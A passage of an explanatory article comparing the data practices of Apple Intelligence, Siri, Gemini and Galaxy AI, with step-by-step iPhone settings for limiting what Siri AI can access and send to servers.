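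EFF wants a per-app permission to block the operating system's AI from accessing an app, similar to the existing permission for location. It also wants a mode that keeps all AI processing on the device, which Samsung already offers.

### Gemini and Galaxy AI compared

Gemini is Google's assistant, available on most Android phones, and Galaxy AI is Samsung's set of features. The table compares the Gemini app with Galaxy AI and with both parts of Apple's system, Siri's older servers and PCC, because those two parts operate under very different rules. Google may protect its other AI features differently.

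| | Apple Intelligence | Siri's older servers | Gemini app | Galaxy AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does processing happen? | On the phone or in PCC | At Apple, when the phone cannot do it | Mainly at Google | On the phone or in the cloud |
| How long does the company keep requests? | Not beyond the reply | Transcripts for up to two years, or longer after review | 18 months by default, or up to three years after review | Not "long-term" |
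| Can people review them? | No, by design | Yes, some | Yes, some | Unclear |
| Do they train models? | No | Yes | Yes, by default | No |
| What can outsiders check? | PCC's published software | Traffic leaving the device | Mainly the user's own activity log | Whether a feature works offline |

Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence vs Google Gemini* (2025) called Google's approach "the complete opposite of what Apple offers". That is roughly true of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), but not of the older Siri. Apple keeps Siri requests for a long time by default, lets human reviewers read some of them and uses them to improve its models, as Google does with Gemini. The main difference is that Apple does not tie Siri transcripts to an account, while Google stores chats in the user's account history.

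Sources differ on how long Google keeps Gemini chats. EFF wrote that Google keeps them forever by default, whereas ConductAtlas' *gemini apps privacy notice*, a third party's summary of Google's terms, gives 18 months, which users can shorten to three. The 18-month figure seems more likely to be current, since Google's notice now refers to an automatic deletion period. Google (2025) said that it keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account, and that deleting one's history does not delete them.

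Google is at least open about using human reviewers. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a message in the app that tells people not to enter anything they "wouldn't want reviewed or used". Users can turn off the setting that saves their activity, but in March 2025 Google still kept chats held with it off for up to 72 hours. In its May 2026 notice, Google (2026) added that it still uses these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

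According to the same notice, Google can turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services regardless of the activity settings. Apple may do something roughly similar by collecting overall trends about the content Apple Intelligence processes, but only from people who have agreed to share device analytics.

Samsung's promises sound closer to Apple's. Its *Your Privacy, Secured* states that Samsung never stores Galaxy AI data long-term or uses it for AI training, wherever the processing happens. Samsung's published training sources are consistent with this, as they consist of public, licensed or purchased, and synthetic data. But "long-term" is vague, and outsiders can't easily test a promise about what happens on a server.

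Samsung's real advantage is the switch that keeps processing on the phone, which Apple Intelligence lacked when Dittmar and colleagues studied it. But Matei (2025), in *Use Galaxy AI without sending data to Samsung*, found the on-device version "not bad. Just incomplete." Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart* (2026) explains that on-device functions work offline, so anyone can partly check the switch by disconnecting the phone and seeing which features still work. This test shows that a feature does not need a server, but it cannot show that the phone sends nothing once it is back online.

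Samsung phones can also run Gemini, and Google's terms cover what users tell it. Someone who picks a Galaxy phone because of Samsung's promises therefore has to notice which assistant is answering, much as an iPhone owner has to notice when Siri passes a question to ChatGPT.

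## Settings that limit what Apple's AI can see and send

Apple has granted one of EFF's two requests. iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, lets users keep Siri out of particular apps. Apple still offers no mode that keeps all AI processing on the phone, so anyone who wants that has to combine several narrower settings.

### Keeping Siri out of an app

Siri AI can search messages, emails and photos, and answer questions about what is on the screen. Apple (2026) said in June that Siri could also use information from other companies' apps if their developers connected them to Spotlight, the iPhone's search system. In EFF's September guide, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) warned that the new Siri needs deeper access to the phone to be useful.

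At first, users had no simple way to refuse Siri access to their personal data. Adorno (2026) advised readers in *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* to turn off "Learn from this App" for each app. This was probably not enough, since Magid had found that the older Siri kept sending WhatsApp messages to Apple after he set it not to learn from WhatsApp. EFF advised turning off a different setting, "Show Content in Search", but this did not stop Siri from reading the screen.

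iOS 27.2 replaced these controls with a single list, as MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026) explains. Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, gives the steps: go to Settings > Siri > Excluded Apps > Add Apps, select the apps and tap the checkmark. Evans (2026), in *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*, was still recommending the list on 1 December.

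According to Apple, excluding an app stops Siri from using its information for personalisation, taking actions in it, or using its data for suggestions elsewhere. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the setting. Citing EFF, the privacy site anoni.net adds in *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) that Siri can no longer read an excluded app's screen. The drawback is that Siri can't read out or answer messages in an excluded chat app.

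The block applies only to the app itself, so if someone saves a screenshot of an excluded WhatsApp chat, Siri AI may still find it in Photos. Apps built for older versions of Siri have a separate control at Settings > Siri > Suggestions > [app name] > Use with Siri.

According to anoni.net's summary of Apple's release notes, the same update lets Siri AI use photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemail, and Safari's browsing history and reading list. It can also remember past conversations. Someone who was comfortable with Siri AI in September might want to look at the list again.

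Android users have less control over individual apps. EFF found that they can choose which apps connect to Gemini, but they cannot block its access to a particular app's notifications or screen content. Signal does not connect to Gemini, but that does not prevent Gemini from accessing Signal's notifications or what it shows on screen.

### Siri AI, Siri Classic and ChatGPT

Siri Classic, the older assistant, remains available in iOS 27, and Apple describes Siri AI as opt-in. When Siri AI is on, the phone may handle a request itself or send it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). When it is off, no Siri requests go to PCC. The phone handles them itself "whenever possible" and sends the rest to Apple's ordinary servers, which can read them.

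Siri Classic can access much less of what is on the phone than Siri AI can, but the requests it sends to Apple have weaker protection. It is the better choice for someone who mostly worries about an assistant searching old messages, while someone who often asks questions that need a server may be better off with Siri AI.

Apple has narrowed what it keeps. Under its February 2026 policy, it could store transcripts of Siri requests by default, but under the October version, they are among the additional data it collects from people who opt in. Apple still stores search queries by default, and it may keep other details, such as the category of a request, for up to two years.

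Users can turn off Siri in Settings > Siri > Turn Off Siri. If they also turn off Dictation, the phone deletes the transcripts it has stored for personalisation. Deleting these local copies does not necessarily remove anything Apple already holds.

In *5 Essential Siri AI Privacy Settings You Need To Change*, Adorno (2026) says the switch for the ChatGPT extension is at Settings > Siri > ChatGPT. He sees no need to keep the extension now that Siri AI can do more on its own. People who never turned it on don't need to change anything.

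Turning off the ChatGPT extension may not hide ChatGPT. In a test version of iOS 27, 9to5Mac found that the Siri app offered ChatGPT as an alternative to Siri whether or not the extension was on. Switching did not pass the earlier conversation to ChatGPT, so someone who switched by accident would not share that conversation. The extension setting also doesn't affect what people type into OpenAI's own app.

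### The missing Apple Intelligence switch

On iOS 18, users could turn off all of Apple Intelligence with one switch, which Beebom Gadgets' *how to turn off apple intelligence on iphone* locates at Settings > Apple Intelligence & Siri > Apple Intelligence. They could also turn off individual features, such as notification summaries. EFF's *How to* guide to iPhone privacy settings, written for iOS 26, still lists disabling Apple Intelligence as a separate step.

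The day after iOS 27 came out, a security researcher complained that the update had removed this switch and turned features back on for people who had disabled them. Apple's documentation fits the first part of the complaint. Its current instructions refer to a "Siri" menu, whereas those from December 2025 referred to an "Apple Intelligence & Siri" menu. Apple's September 2026 privacy page for Apple Intelligence explains how to turn off analytics, but not how to turn off Apple Intelligence itself.

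The second part is too broad if it includes Siri AI, which Apple and EFF both describe as opt-in. It may well be right about other features, such as writing assistance. Apple's privacy pages don't explain what happens to a user's earlier choice after an update, so anyone who switched Apple Intelligence off should check the individual features.

The main remaining broad control is Screen Time, Apple's tool for parental controls and limits on phone use. Apple confirms that users can block Siri at Settings > Screen Time > Content & Privacy Restrictions > Other Features > Siri, and that Dictation has its own entry beside it, so blocking one does not block the other.

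When iOS 27 came out, Screen Time also had a restriction on writing assistance and a choice between Siri AI and Siri Classic. Choosing Siri Classic did not change the other restrictions on the page, so users who also wanted to block writing assistance had to do that separately.

Employers that manage their staff's phones face a similar problem. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum from the iOS 27 test period, one employer asked whether it could restrict Apple Intelligence to on-device processing. An Apple product manager replied that there was no such control, but that organisations could turn off individual features that might use PCC or an outside AI service.

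### Sharing data to improve Apple's models

People who enable Siri AI now see a screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", according to *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026). It asks them to let Apple collect their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve Siri and Apple's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Apple Intelligence. They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

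This departs from Apple's position on 1 January, when Apple (2026) stated that it did not use "our users’ private personal data or user interactions" to train its foundation models, with no exception for people who agreed. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) attributes the new policy to Apple's need for customer data to make Siri AI work well.

Apple already used Siri transcripts to improve Siri and its speech recognition, so the change is smaller than that headline might suggest. Apple now also uses people's interactions to improve its foundation models, but it asks first, unlike Google with Gemini.

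The opt-in does not necessarily break Apple's promise that PCC deletes requests, since Apple could collect a separate copy from the phone. But users who opt in give up much of the benefit of that deletion. Apple also collects their conversation history in the Siri app.

Under the terms of the older programme, Improve Siri and Dictation, Apple may store recordings, transcripts, Siri's replies and the links a person opens from its answers. The two-year limit and the exception for reviewed material apply here too. Reviewers may also see relevant context, such as the names of contacts, although only Apple employees can listen to the audio. A person who dictates messages may therefore be sharing information about friends who were never asked to agree.

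Users can withdraw from the Siri programme at Settings > Privacy & Security > Analytics & Improvements. Searches have a separate switch, Help Apple Improve Search, at Settings > Search. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, Apple still stores searches made through Siri if someone turns off the search switch but stays in the Siri programme. Users have to turn off both settings to stop both kinds of storage.

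### The Apple Intelligence Report

The Apple Intelligence Report logs the requests a phone has sent to PCC. Apple's US documentation now lists it as the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, under Settings > Privacy & Security. Apple's UK page still uses the old name, so the label may differ between phones.

The user can export a file covering either the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025) reproduces Apple's instructions to open the file in a text reader. The file is in JSON, a format designed mainly for programs, so it is unpleasant to read.

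The log is mainly useful for checking whether a particular task left the phone. It includes requests that began on an Apple Watch and requests that supported features sent to an extension such as ChatGPT, if the user has turned one on. Without the log, most people would need Magid's equipment to learn this much.

An empty file is much weaker evidence. The log can be empty because the phone has sent nothing to PCC since the user last changed the period it covers, and it may miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. Apple describes it as a record of PCC and extension requests only, so it probably wouldn't include the traffic Magid found going to Siri's older servers. It also can't show what a server did with a request after receiving it.

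### Writing help without sharing messages

Suppose someone wants help wording a reply to a friend who has sent them bad medical news. They do not want the friend's message to leave the phone. On an iPhone with Siri AI, the following arrangement comes fairly close:

1. Add Messages and any other chat apps to Excluded Apps.
2. Turn off the ChatGPT extension, and do not select ChatGPT in the Siri app.
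3. Turn off Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence and Help Apple Improve Search.
4. Draft the reply in Notes without copying the friend's words or naming them, then paste it into Messages.

The first step keeps Siri AI from reading the friend's message. The second keeps the draft from OpenAI. The third limits what Apple stores but does not stop the phone from sending a request, and the fourth keeps the friend's message out of that request.

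Even after these four steps, the draft reply may still leave the phone, so they are not enough if the reply matters as much as the friend's message. Dittmar and colleagues found that proofreading and rewriting ran locally on macOS 15.4, but that was before Apple built writing tools into Siri AI. Siri AI may use PCC, and anoni.net notes that the screen does not show when it does.

When a writing request needs information from the web, such as a hospital's visiting hours for a letter, Apple may also receive all or part of the request as a search. Apple's promise to delete data sent to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) does not cover that search. Looking up the hours separately and typing them in would keep the rest of the letter out of the search.

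The user can check where a request is processed by trying it with a harmless draft of about the same length as the real one. They set the Apple Intelligence Report to 15 minutes, ask for the same kind of help and export the report. If the draft appears in it, the request used Private Cloud Compute (PCC). If not, the phone probably handled the request itself, but it may send the next one to PCC.

The stricter option is to leave Siri AI off, block writing assistance in Screen Time and type the reply unaided. This protects the message better, but the user loses the writing help they wanted. Dictating the reply to Siri Classic could send the text to Apple's ordinary servers. Keyboard dictation may be a safe alternative if Keyboard Settings shows that the phone processes it on the device.

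iPhone owners in the EU are already partway there, because Apple (2026) counts its integrated writing tools among the Siri AI features they do not get. Elsewhere, another company's writing app may be the best compromise. The employer on Apple's forum noted that developers can now keep their apps' AI requests on the device. The user would have to trust the developer to do so, and to send nothing else.

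None of these settings protects the reply once it reaches the friend. If the friend uses Siri AI and has not excluded Messages, their assistant can read the reply.
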